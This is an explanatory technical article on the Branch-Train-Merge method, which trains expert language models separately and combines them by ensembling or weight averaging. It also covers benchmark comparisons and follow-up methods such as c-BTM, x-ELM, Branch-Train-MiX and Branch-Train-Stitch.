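# Branch-Train-Merge: training expert language models separately and combining them

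## What is Branch-Train-Merge, and how does it train and combine its experts?

Branch-Train-Merge (BTM) is a method for training a language model as a collection of separate models, each specializing in one kind of text. Li, Gururangan and colleagues at the University of Washington, Meta AI and the Allen Institute for AI introduced it in *Branch-Train-Merge* (August 2022). BTM copies a partly trained model and trains each copy on a different body of text, such as court opinions or computer code, with no communication between the copies. A user then either runs several copies together and mixes their predictions, or averages their weights into a single model. The method is meant to avoid the need to keep all processors synchronized, as ordinary training requires.

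### Ordinary training and its cost

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that really did come next receive higher probabilities. The usual score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, meaning text it did not see in training. For a text of $N$ tokens,

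$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Training a large model on one processor would take far too long, so developers spread the work across many. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard arrangement, called synchronized training. Every GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI training) holds a copy of the model and uses its own small batch of text to compute a gradient, the direction in which the weights should move. The GPUs then average their gradients and all apply the same update, so that they hold identical weights before the next batch. Models too big for one GPU need many GPUs per copy,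 which adds more communication between GPUs.

The exchange happens at every step and covers every weight. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 GPUs at once, and Google trained PaLM-540B on 6,144 chips (Gururangan, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*). Participants must also wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper on looser forms of synchronization, points out that a slowdown in one participant delays the entire computation.

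Failures are worse than slowdowns. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a model trained on about 16,000 GPUs, counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, and a single broken GPU could force the whole job to restart. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) found the losses bearable at 32,000 GPUs, where recovery takes 3 to 5 per cent of the time. At 100,000 GPUs, something fails about every 18 minutes and recovery takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44 per cent of the time for training. Their method raises this to 80 per cent by restarting only the group of GPUs that contains the fault while the other groups keep training. The groups still exchange gradients at every step, so these failures are a reason to loosen the coupling between processors, but they don't by themselves justify removing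 it entirely, as BTM does.

### Where the idea of experts came from

Dividing a task among specialist networks is an old idea. When one network learns several subtasks, a weight change that helps with one can interfere with another. To address this, *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed a set of expert networks and a gating network that selects which expert should handle each case. When tested on distinguishing four vowels in data from 75 speakers, the mixtures reached the same accuracy as ordinary networks in about half as many passes through the training data.

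In that system, the experts and the gating network learn together, and training determines how the work is divided among the experts. A footnote by Jacobs and colleagues mentions a method much closer to BTM, in which Hampshire and Waibel in 1989 trained each expert separately on a subtask they assigned beforehand.

The mixture-of-experts models of today follow the 1991 design, with learned gating. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, alternates attention blocks, which carry information between tokens, with feedforward blocks, which process each token on its own. A mixture-of-experts model replaces a feedforward block with several parallel ones, the expert layers, and adds a small component called a router that picks a few of them for each token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) describes layers with up to thousands of experts, of which only a handful run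 for any one input. In current open models, according to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), the router is usually a single linear map. It turns the vector that represents a token into one score per expert layer, keeps the $k$ highest scores (top-$k$ selection) and rescales them to sum to 1. The output is then

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

where $x$ is the token's vector, $S$ the selected set, $E_i$ an expert layer and $g_i$ its rescaled score.

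This design lets a model be large while keeping the computation per token small. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 expert layers in each such block and uses 8 of them for a given token, so only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion weights are active. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion weights and activates 49 billion, about 3 per cent. But an expert layer is a fragment of a network and cannot produce text alone. The design also still requires communication between GPUs, because tokens on one may need expert layers on another. In the 2023 paper, Gururangan and colleagues list this traffic among the reasons such models had been slow to spread.

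DEMix layers, the immediate forerunner of BTM, removed the learned router. Gururangan and colleagues replaced every feedforward block with eight expert layers, one per domain. A domain is a subset of the training text that comes from one source: newswire sentences, news articles, computer science papers, medical papers, US court opinions, general web pages, Reddit comments or Amazon reviews. During training, a document's domain label determines which expert layers process it. The GPUs work in eight groups, and each group shares updates to its expert layers only among its own GPUs. All domains share the attention blocks and the rest of the model, so all the GPUs still synchronize those parts.

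Assigning each text to a single domain turned out to be too rigid. With 1.3 billion parameters per GPU, an ordinary model had a perplexity of 28.4 on Reddit comments, and DEMix did worse, at 30.6, when it used only the expert layers for Reddit. It reached 28.1 when it combined the experts for all eight domains, using weights estimated from the text. For Reddit comments, these weights were about 80 per cent for Reddit, 11 per cent for general web text and 8 per cent for news. BTM kept the weighting method, the eight domains and the definition of a domain by source, but it gives each domain an entire model instead of sharing parts between domains.

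### The algorithm

Training starts with the seed model, an ordinary language model trained on a mixed corpus using synchronized training. It gives all the later models a common starting point, which improves their predictions on unfamiliar text and is necessary for averaging them.

Branching then creates new expert models. In the first round each one is a plain copy of the seed model. In later rounds, when the set already contains expert models with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, a new one can start from a weighted average of them:

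$$\theta_{k+1} \leftarrow \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\theta_i$$

Li and colleagues also tried starting from the single nearest expert model, but they got the best results from averaging the expert models, with more weight on those whose domains most resemble the new domain.

Next, each new expert model trains on the text of its own domain, independently of the others. It uses the ordinary loss, which rewards high probabilities for the tokens that actually follow. The GPUs assigned to one expert model still synchronize among themselves, but not with the GPUs assigned to other expert models. Computer scientists call work that splits into independent tasks like this embarrassingly parallel. In the largest of the eight-domain experiments, 128 GPUs trained a seed model of 1.3 billion parameters together and then split into eight groups of 16, one for each expert model. The groups did not have to run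 at the same time, so a laboratory with only 16 GPUs could have trained the eight expert models one after another.

The last step, merging, has a misleading name. It does not fuse any weights. If $E$ is the current set, merging means only

$$E' = E \cup \{\theta_{k+1}\}$$

that is, the finished expert model joins the collection and everything already there stays as it was. Any blending happens later, when somebody uses the set. Taking a domain out is just as simple, since one deletes its expert model. Li and colleagues say that this guarantees the removal of the domain's influence, provided the seed model never saw the same data. The branching rule implies another condition, because an expert model that started from an average including the deleted one still carries traces of it.

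After merging, the cycle can repeat with new domains. Li and colleagues ran four rounds and ended with 64 domains, from medical papers to Ruby code. Each domain had its own expert model with 350 million parameters, for a total of 22.4 billion, and training each expert took four GPUs. The procedure requires a domain label for every document, and documents in large web crawls often lack one. In 2023, Gururangan and colleagues presented a successor, c-BTM, that sorts documents into domains by automatic clustering.

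### Ensembling: mixing the predictions

To ensemble, one runs the same text through several expert models and takes a weighted average of their probabilities for the next token. With $n$ expert models and a variable $D$ for the domain of the text,

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, D=j)\; p(D=j \mid x_{<t})$$

The first factor is the probability that expert model $j$ gives to the token. The second is the weight of that expert model, called the domain posterior: the estimated probability that the text so far belongs to domain $j$. It comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

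$$p(D=j \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_{<t} \mid D=j)\; p(D=j)}{\sum_{j'=1}^{n} p(x_{<t} \mid D=j')\; p(D=j')}$$

Computing this requires no extra network. The likelihood $p(x_{<t} \mid D=j)$ is the product of the probabilities that expert $j$ gave to the tokens already read, so an expert that has predicted the text well so far gets more weight in the next prediction.

Take three expert models, for law, medicine and code, with equal priors $p(D=j)$, and a text whose likelihoods under the three stand in the ratio 8:1:1. The weights are then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the expert models give the next word the probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the mixture gives it

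$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.43$$

whereas a plain average would give about 0.27. The prior matters too. Had it been 0.2 for law and 0.4 for each of the others, the weights would have come out at roughly 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and the mixture at 0.38.

The likelihood of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so small advantages grow fast. If one expert model gives each token 5 per cent more probability than another, its likelihood is about 130 times higher after 100 tokens. This is probably much of the reason that most of the weight usually fell on a few models when Li and colleagues used 64 of them. For tweets about COVID-19, which had no expert model of their own, the Twitter expert model got a weight of 0.48 and the one for 2021 news got 0.29. The weight was more spread out for some texts. For bills before the US Congress, the expert model for Supreme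 Court opinions got the highest weight, 0.21, and the top three weights added up to less than 0.5.

BTM estimates the prior from a sample of the kind of text the user expects. It computes the domain posterior at the end of each of 100 blocks of 1,024 tokens, then combines the results in a moving average whose weights fall by a factor of 0.3 from one block to the next. It keeps this prior fixed for the whole test. Because the weights fall so quickly, a few blocks must dominate the average.

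Li and colleagues list the need for a sample among the limitations of their method, and Gururangan and colleagues add in the c-BTM paper that the method assumes neighbouring documents are of the same kind. The DEMix experiments suggest that the sample may be unnecessary. On eight domains absent from training, the largest DEMix model had a perplexity of 17.0 with a prior from sample text, 17.1 with a prior continually updated from the test text, and 18.7 with equal priors. However, the DEMix experts were layers in a partly shared network, and each test stayed within one domain, which makes a running estimate easier.

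### Parameter averaging: mixing the weights

The alternative is to collapse the set into one model of the original size before running anything:

$$\theta = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,\theta_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j = 1$$

Each parameter in the new model is the weighted mean of the corresponding parameters in the expert models, which all have the same architecture. The formula looks like the one for ensembling, but a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters is not the same as averaging the predictions. In the example above, a model made of 0.8 parts law, 0.1 medicine and 0.1 code would not generally give the next word a probability of 0.43, and the model has to be run to find the actual probability.

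Li and colleagues tried three settings for the weights $w_j$. The uniform setting gives each of the $k$ expert models the same weight, $1/k$. The argmax setting puts all the weight on the expert model with the highest domain posterior. The third setting uses the domain posterior as the weights, computed on sample text from the target domain. Posterior weights worked best overall, and uniform weights did worse than an ordinary model trained on all the domains together.

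Even with good mixing weights, the averaged model is a compromise for one kind of text as a whole. Those weights are fixed once the average is computed, whereas ensembling can change its weights at every token, for instance when a legal document turns into a table of medical findings.

### What each way costs to run

Running the averaged model takes as much memory and computation as running a single expert model, however many experts were averaged. Ensembling all the experts multiplies both by the number of experts. Ensembling the 64 expert models of 350 million parameters each would pass every token through 22.4 billion parameters, compared with 350 million for the averaged model.

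Few users would need to run all 64 expert models, because most of the weights are close to zero. Li and colleagues found that the top 8 did nearly as well as all 64, which reduces the active parameters to 2.8 billion. Even the top expert alone, which takes the same compute to run as an ordinary model of its size, gave better perplexity for the training compute than a single model trained on everything. Averaging the parameters of all 64 with posterior weights gave better results still, with the same compute at inference. But an ensemble of just two experts tended to beat the average, so averaging is mainly useful when memory or speed is tightly limited.

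Both ways also require computation in advance that these comparisons leave out. To find the weights for a new kind of text, all 64 expert models have to read the sample of 102,400 tokens, which means processing about 6.6 million tokens in total. That is trivial next to training and acceptable for a tool that handles only contracts. It is harder to justify for a general assistant, because the next request could be about anything and a separate averaged model for each topic is hardly practical. c-BTM avoids this step by choosing expert models from the current text alone, while *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combines the feedforward blocks of the expert models into one mixture-of-experts network with a trained router.

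## Does it beat training one model with the same computation?

Models trained with Branch-Train-Merge predict text better than a single model trained with the same computation, if the single model is the same size as each expert. Li and colleagues found this in 2022, and later tests with far more text and in 16 languages had the same result. The advantage shrinks when the single model is larger but trained with the same computation. It is also smaller and less consistent on tasks such as classifying texts or answering questions.

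### Eight domains, four sizes

Li and colleagues compared an ordinary model, DEMix and BTM on the same eight training domains, at four sizes from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. At each size, all three methods got the same number of updates, which was 80,000 for the smallest and 12,000 for the largest. BTM spent half of its updates on the seed model. In the other half, each expert model had an eighth of the GPUs and processed an eighth of the text, so the total computation stayed the same. The test text came from the eight training domains and eight new ones, including tweets, GitHub code and old books.

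Average perplexity over all 16 domains, with the expert models ensembled, was as follows:

| Parameters per model | One model | DEMix | BTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.5 | 20.8 | 19.8 |
| 350 million | 18.5 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| 750 million | 17.0 | 15.6 | 15.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 16.3 | 15.6 | 14.6 |

At the largest size, BTM's perplexity is about 10 per cent lower than the single model's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When Li and colleagues repeated the smallest runs with eight random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.14 for the single model and 0.05 for BTM, while the gap between the two was 2.7. They also compared BTM with the stronger version of the single model, which was trained on equal amounts of data from each domain. Without that balancing, the 1.3-billion-parameter single model had a perplexity of 15.0 on the training domains instead of 14.2.

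BTM also trained faster, because fewer GPUs had to exchange updates. In the branched phase, updates came 5 per cent faster than in ordinary training at 125 million parameters and 33 per cent faster at 1.3 billion. The seed phase is no faster, so if each phase had half the updates, the largest run would finish about 12 per cent sooner. The comparison was with data-parallel training, the simplest form of synchronized training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of distributing the work might change the result, but they expect BTM to keep a strong advantage.

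The bigger objection concerns the cost of running the models. At the largest size, the BTM ensemble has 10.4 billion parameters and uses all of them, eight times as many as the single model. Results on the training domains show how much of the gain remains when the running cost is equal:

| Model with 1.3 billion active parameters, unless noted | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 14.2 |
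| Uniform average of the expert models | 18.0 |
| Best single expert model for each domain | 13.8 |
| Average with posterior weights | 13.4 |
| Ensemble (10.4 billion active) | 13.0 |

About a third of BTM's gain remains with one expert model and two thirds with a weighted average of the experts, so extra computation at inference explains only part of the gain. BTM also has the advantage of sample text from each test domain, which it uses to set its weights and which the ordinary model doesn't get.

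### Where the gain comes from

Ensembles often beat single models, so Li and colleagues tested whether any eight models would do as well. They shuffled the eight domains together, divided the text at random and ran the same procedure. At 1.3 billion parameters, the random ensemble had a perplexity of 17.4 on the training domains, much worse than the single model's 14.2, even though it had as many parameters as the BTM ensemble. Li and colleagues suspect that the models made the same mistakes, which averaging cannot cancel. Another likely reason is that each model saw only an eighth of the text in the second phase but still had to learn all eight domains, while a domain expert has to learn only one.

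Ensembles of unspecialized models can still be useful. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that ensembling independently trained models gets more out of a limited amount of text. But it assumes that computation is plentiful, whereas BTM is compared with a single model trained with the same computation. The paper also supports training the models independently, since ten models trained jointly as an ensemble had a loss only 0.02 lower than a single model.

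Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, repeated the check on data division with small recurrent networks. Networks trained on clusters of similar text again did better than those trained on random shares. They also found large gains from splitting the model, but most of their experiments use a training method that estimates gradients from random changes to the weights, and splitting makes those estimates less noisy. One therefore cannot assume that ordinary training would gain as much.

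The seed phase matters mainly for unfamiliar text. Li and colleagues tried skipping it and started all eight expert models from the same random weights. At 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity rose only from 13.0 to 13.3 on the training domains, but from 16.3 to 17.8 on new domains. When the experts were ensembled, results were similar whether the seed phase took 20 or 80 per cent of the training computation, or anything in between. Within that range, lower shares worked better for the training domains and higher shares for the new ones.

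At 125 million parameters, Branch-Train-Merge beat a single ordinary model even when its seed model was trained only on JavaScript code. Average perplexity over the 16 domains was 22.0 with the JavaScript seed, 20.0 with a seed trained on all eight training domains, and 22.7 for the single model.

Averaging the weights depends much more on the seed phase. Without one, the averaged model had a perplexity in the thousands, even though the expert models had started from identical random weights. The experts therefore need to share some training as well as a starting point. Averaging worked best when the seed phase took about 60 to 70 per cent of the budget.

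### Sixty-four domains

In the 64-domain experiment, the two approaches used different amounts of computation. Training all the expert models took 2,565 GPU-hours, while training a single 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same domains took 6,144. The ensemble of experts roughly matched the single model with about 42 per cent of the GPU time.

Part of the reason is that the single model did worse, on average, on the earlier domains as more were added. Li and colleagues trained it from scratch on 8, 16, 32 and then 64 domains, using 6,144 GPU-hours each time, and its average perplexity on the earlier domains rose. Adding domains doesn't change expert models that have already finished training.

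However, the full ensemble has 17 times as many active parameters as the single model, and even the top 8 expert models have about twice as many. Each use therefore takes more computation, which could eventually exceed the computation saved in training if the model is used heavily. The order of the domains could also affect the result, but Li and colleagues put most of them in a random order and did not test other orders.

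### Clusters instead of labels

c-BTM replaces BTM's source labels with clusters that Gururangan and colleagues compute from the words. It represents each document by a tf-idf vector, in which a word counts for more if it is frequent in the document and rare in the rest of the corpus. It compresses these vectors to 100 dimensions and groups them with k-means, a procedure that alternates between assigning documents to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the mean of its documents.

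Ordinary k-means can produce a few huge clusters and many tiny ones, which would leave some expert models short of text. c-BTM therefore requires equal sizes while it looks for the centres. With $N$ documents $w_1, \dots, w_N$ and $K$ centres $h_1, \dots, h_K$, it chooses the assignments $a_1, \dots, a_N$ that solve

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert w_i - h_{a_i} \rVert \quad \text{with exactly } N/K \text{ documents per cluster.}$$

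Once the centres are fixed, each document goes to the nearest one. Balancing made little difference with 8 clusters but consistently improved perplexity with 32.

The centres also replace BTM's sample text. At inference, c-BTM turns the text so far into a vector $h_x$ in the same way and gives expert model $j$ the weight

$$p(D=j \mid x_{<t}) \propto \operatorname{top-}k\left[\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_x - h_j\rVert^2}{T}\right)\right].$$

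Top-$k$ selection works as it does in a router. The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the weights fall with distance. If the squared distances to three centres are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.1 gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 1 gives 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, which is close to a plain average.

Whether the ensemble beat a single model trained with the same computation depended on the temperature. With 32 expert models trained on 84 billion tokens of web text, and all 32 active, perplexity was 13.01 at a temperature of 0.1 and 15.04 at a temperature of 1, compared with 13.82 for the single model. The ensemble did worse at the higher temperature because irrelevant expert models had too much weight.

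Gururangan and colleagues started from Meta's already trained OPT models and continued training on up to 168 billion tokens of web text or academic papers, split into clusters with one expert model for each. The baseline was the same OPT model trained further on the same text without splitting it. Using more than one cluster always beat the baseline. The best number of clusters rose with the amount of training text, reaching 16 at 168 billion tokens for both corpora. With too many clusters, each expert gets too little text, though even 128 clusters beat one. Starting from OPT-6.7B instead of OPT-1.3B gave the same pattern with smaller gaps, probably because the larger model had already been trained with much more computation.

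Only a few of the expert models need to run. In the 32-cluster example, perplexity was 13.55 with the top expert model alone, 13.16 with the top 2, and 13.05 with the top 4, which is nearly the same as with all 32. A single expert model again kept about a third of the gain.

As in BTM, dividing the text at random gave worse results than training one model, and the gap grew with the number of clusters. Dividing it by cluster and by source label worked about equally well. On eight parts of the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, perplexity was 8.3 with eight clusters, 8.4 with eight source labels and 8.5 with a single model. These differences are small, and the runs were short, at 5.2 billion tokens.

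Gururangan and colleagues also compared c-BTM with a mixture-of-experts model, but the comparison is weak evidence that c-BTM beats a well-trained one. They built the model by sparse upcycling, which duplicates the feedforward blocks of an ordinary model and trains everything jointly. With 32 expert layers per block, it beat c-BTM at small budgets, then fell behind even the ordinary model, and its loss exploded at the largest budgets. Training diverged unless they used a learning rate ten times lower than for the other models. These results show that this recipe was unstable when moved to new text.

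### What if the single model is larger?

Most of these tests keep the single model the same size and train it on more text. A developer with a larger budget would usually train a larger model too, so the comparison that matters in practice is with the best single model that could be trained for the same money.

Gururangan and colleagues compared 16 expert models of 1.3 billion parameters each with a single 6.7-billion-parameter model. Running the top 4 experts, for 5.2 billion active parameters, matched the single model's perplexity on web text with 3.5 times less training computation. Both totals include the computation from Meta's original training, which was much greater for the larger model, so the ratio depends on how long Meta had trained each one. A user would also have to store all 20.8 billion parameters of the expert models, even though only a quarter of them run at a time.

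A comparison with models trained from scratch avoids the first problem. In *No Need to Talk*, Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2024) dropped the seed model and trained up to 32 expert models independently. Each expert is paired with a tiny language model of 4.4 million parameters. The expert whose tiny model best predicts the first 256 tokens of a text handles the rest, so only one of the large models runs. The tiny models learn how to divide the texts by repeatedly training on the ones they predict best. They exchange a few megabytes about 100 times during their training, and after that the experts need no communication.

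This system's perplexity was up to almost 18 per cent better than that of a single model of the same size, 1.3 billion parameters. The system used less than 1 per cent more computation in training and less than 3 per cent more in inference. But in the largest run the single model trained on 2 trillion tokens, a great deal for its size, while each of the 32 expert models trained on about 60 billion.

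The expert models had a smaller advantage over a larger single model. With 32 expert models of 335 million parameters each, Filippova and colleagues reached a perplexity of 9.07, compared with 9.11 for a single 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with slightly less computation. The two approaches therefore performed about equally well for similar training computation. The expert models needed about a third of the computation at inference but roughly eight times the storage. Saving computation at inference could justify the extra storage, but it is a different benefit from the better predictions suggested by the equal-size comparisons.

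The same caution applies to the largest advantage claimed so far. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) trained models of 100 million to 2.7 billion parameters on web text in 16 clusters. They fitted a formula that predicts the loss from the model's size and the amounts of general and specialized text. They estimate that at large budgets a single model would need up to 50 times as much text to match expert models that split off at the best moment. In their formula, a small model trained only on general text has a higher minimum loss than a specialized one, however much text it gets, though a larger single model's minimum would be lower. Near the small model's minimum, any further improvement takes an enormous amount of text, so the multiplier becomes huge.

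Their work is more useful on the question of when to branch. Suppose the seed model has trained on $D$ tokens and there is budget for a few more. These can all go to the seed model, or each of $K$ expert models can get one $K$th of them. If $D'$ is the number of tokens per expert model and $L$ the loss summed over the domains, splitting starts to pay when

$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial D'}\right| > K\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial D}\right|.$$

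With 16 clusters, splitting is therefore worthwhile only once a token of specialized text helps its own expert model 16 times as much as a token of general text helps the seed model on an average domain. Larger models reach this point later. It is better to split after this point than right at it, because a longer run justifies a longer seed phase. As the budget grows, the best seed phase gets longer in tokens but takes up a smaller share of the total. This adds to Li and colleagues' finding that a wide range of shares works, which they tested at only one budget per model size.

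Seto and colleagues illustrate the reason with invented phone books. They trained a model of 12.9 million parameters on two sets of 80,000 names and numbers. When the sets were identical, splitting the model into experts only wasted training. When the sets shared half or none of their entries and training was limited, accuracy was highest if 20 to 40 per cent of the training used both sets together. Accuracy fell with more joint training because one small model could not memorize everything. This supports the view that expert models help by adding capacity, as a larger single model also does.

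### Sixteen languages

It is harder for a single model to cover many languages than many topics, because languages share less vocabulary. Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, applied BTM to 16 languages under the name x-ELM. They started from XGLM, an existing multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, and trained eight expert models on two languages each, paired by linguistic similarity. At test time, only the expert for the text's language ran, so inference took the same computation as a single model, though the user has to know which language the text is in.

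After 10.5 billion tokens of further training, the expert models had an average perplexity of 12.19, compared with 12.97 for a single model trained on all the languages. After 21 billion tokens, the averages were 11.77 and 12.68. The expert models did better in every language. Blevins and colleagues report an average improvement of 1.20, but they compare the experts after 21 billion tokens with the single model after 10.5 billion. With equal training, the improvement is 0.78 at 10.5 billion tokens and 0.91 at 21 billion.

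Expert models for two languages beat expert models for one in 15 of the 16 cases, so more specialization was not always better. The exception was Swahili, which the method had paired with Vietnamese, a distant language. Training on a related language evidently helps a model enough to make up for sharing it between two languages.

The gains were largest for some languages that XGLM had not been trained on. Blevins and colleagues added Azerbaijani, Hebrew, Polish and Swedish by branching from the expert model for a related or better-resourced language, such as Turkish for Azerbaijani. Perplexity on Azerbaijani was 32.7 with this method and 65.7 with a single model trained on all four languages together. The gap was similar for Hebrew but only about one point for Polish and Swedish.

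### Tasks instead of perplexity

Lower perplexity does not guarantee better answers. Gururangan and colleagues tested c-BTM on six text classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a review, with eight worked examples in each prompt. These are the average scores after training on 168 billion tokens, except for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which had 20 billion:

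| Model | Active parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.3 billion | 66.2% |
| c-BTM, top 1 of 16 | 1.3 billion | 65.4% |
| c-BTM, top 4 of 16 | 5.2 billion | 68.8% |
| c-BTM, all 16 | 20.8 billion | 69.9% |
| One larger model | 6.7 billion | 69.0% |

With equal computation at inference, the single model was slightly ahead. The top expert model beat it on only two of the six tasks in Gururangan and colleagues' scores, although they write that the expert usually wins. Running more expert models improves the scores, and the top 4 came close to the larger single model.

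The choice of expert model seems to be part of the problem. In another test, Gururangan and colleagues tried each expert model on the worked examples and favoured those that got the most right over those trained on the most similar text. The top expert model then averaged 68.1 per cent, above the single model. A task's examples can resemble one kind of text even when the skill it needs comes from another. This method takes more computation to set up, because all 16 expert models have to attempt the examples before the first real question.

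In the multilingual tests, the gains in perplexity mostly did not lead to better scores. Without worked examples, Blevins and colleagues' expert models scored 57.8 per cent on choosing the right ending for a story, compared with 56.1 for the single model. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, they scored 44.2, compared with 44.3. On recognizing paraphrases, a yes-or-no task, both scored close to chance.

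Filippova and colleagues have the best results on tasks when inference uses the same amount of computation. Their 32 expert models, with 1.3 billion parameters each, were 3 points more accurate than the single model on the harder of two sets of school science questions, 2 points on the easier set and 3 points on a test of everyday reasoning. On MMLU, a multi-subject exam, they were 1 point more accurate overall and did at least as well in 42 of the 56 subjects in the version used. The paper also found that its tiny language models divide text better than c-BTM's tf-idf vectors when only a short opening is available, as in a typical question.

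In all of these tasks, the model picks its answer from a few choices. The tasks don't test whether an ensemble can write a long program or follow instructions through a conversation, where the relevant expert model may change along the way. Later work tests BTM on more kinds of benchmarks, often as a baseline for methods that join the expert models into one network, as in *FlexOlmo* (2025).

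## Can separately trained experts be turned into a single model?

BTM produces a set of models that is awkward to improve further. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model on example answers and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and both steps adjust a single set of weights. *Branch-Train-MiX*, a paper from Meta, describes the lack of a single model to fine-tune as BTM's main drawback. Averaging the experts' parameters produces a single model, but it predicts less well than the ensemble and suits only the kind of text used to choose each expert's share of the average. Later methods combine the experts in other ways, and most of them bring back some joint training.

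### Feedforward blocks become expert layers

Branch-Train-MiX (BTX) starts like BTM, by training copies of a seed model separately on different domains. It then builds a mixture-of-experts model from them. At each layer $l$ of the new network, the feedforward blocks of the $N$ expert models sit side by side as expert layers. BTX averages all the other weights, including the attention blocks, on the assumption that these are less specialized. It also adds a router, so that the output for a token's vector $x$ is

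$$\mathrm{FF}^{\,l}_{\text{MoE}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(W_l x)\,\mathrm{FF}^{\,l}_i(x)$$

where $\mathrm{FF}^{\,l}_i$ is the feedforward block from expert model $i$ and $W_l$ is the router's weight matrix. The function $g$ is the usual top-$k$ selection with $k = 2$, so only two expert layers run for each token.

These parts have not been trained together, so the last step is ordinary synchronized training of the whole network on text from all the domains. During this step, the router learns where to send each token, and the averaged weights adjust to the combined network.

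Meta tested BTX with Llama-2 7B as the seed model. It trained expert models on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, 210 billion of code and 42 billion of Wikipedia, and added the unchanged seed model as a fourth. Joint training took another 80 billion tokens. The average below covers 12 tasks, including reasoning tests and a multi-subject exam:

| Model | Maths | Code | World knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
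| Seed model | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 | 40.7 |
| One model, same text as BTX | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 44.5 |
| BTM, top 2 | 21.5 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 43.4 |
| Sparse upcycling, similar computation | 28.2 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| BTX, top 2 | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 47.9 |

The comparison puts BTM at a disadvantage because it had no joint training stage and so trained on 80 billion fewer tokens. About half of its deficit comes from world knowledge questions, where it scored far below the seed model, even though the seed model was one of its four expert models. The method for choosing expert models, which compared word frequencies as c-BTM does, evidently often chose the wrong ones, although BTM did beat BTX on code.

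The comparison with the single model is also uneven, because BTX uses 11.1 billion parameters per token and the single model uses 6.7 billion. Sparse upcycling is a better test of separate training, because it has the same architecture as BTX but trains everything jointly from the start. It scored 0.6 points lower than BTX with about 9 per cent more computation. The gap is small, but it suggests that training the expert models separately did no harm. Separate training also let BTX process 533 billion tokens, compared with 252 billion for upcycling, and only 23 per cent of BTX's computation went into the joint stage.

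This result is the opposite of the one in the c-BTM experiments, where sparse upcycling was unstable and performed worse than an ordinary model. Meta used a larger seed model and only four expert layers per block, and it could train all its models with the same learning rate. The earlier failure is therefore stronger evidence against that recipe than against joint training in general.

In shorter runs, with 10 billion tokens of joint training, freezing the expert layers during this stage made no difference to the average score, so the useful changes must be mostly in the router and the averaged weights. Without an extra loss term that rewards using all the expert layers equally, the router almost stopped using the one for code. The model then scored 19.5 instead of 27.4 on a coding test, but 34.6 instead of 29.8 on a test of school maths.

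### Connecting complete models

Joint training in BTX changes the expert models, which makes it hard to replace one later. Zhang, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) proposed Branch-Train-Stitch (*BTS*), which freezes the seed model and all the experts and trains only small layers that connect them. At some depths, these layers mix the experts' internal vectors into the seed model's, and at others they pass information from the seed model to the experts. The final prediction comes from the seed model.

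One test compared these methods using a seed model of 2.7 billion parameters and expert models for code, maths and languages other than English. Branch-Train-Stitch averaged 28.1 on eight benchmarks, compared with 26.9 for BTM and 25.7 for parameter averaging. BTX scored 27.4 when all its expert layers ran and 25.7 when only one ran for each token. BTM beat this one-expert version of BTX but used 10.8 billion active parameters, compared with 2.9 billion. The test used Bayes' rule to weight BTM's experts, which may partly explain why BTM did better than in Meta's test.

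The clearest case for learned connections is a task that needs two skills at once. Zhang and colleagues combined a maths expert model with a Russian one and tested the result on maths problems in Russian. BTM scored 9.6, the same as the Russian expert alone, which suggests that the Russian model got nearly all the weight because it predicts Russian text best. Branch-Train-Stitch scored 16.0 and BTX up to 17.6. Both had trained on 2 billion tokens of Russian maths text, but training the seed model on the same text raised its score only from 12.8 to 14.0. None of the joined models did well without this text, so the connections needed examples to combine the two skills.

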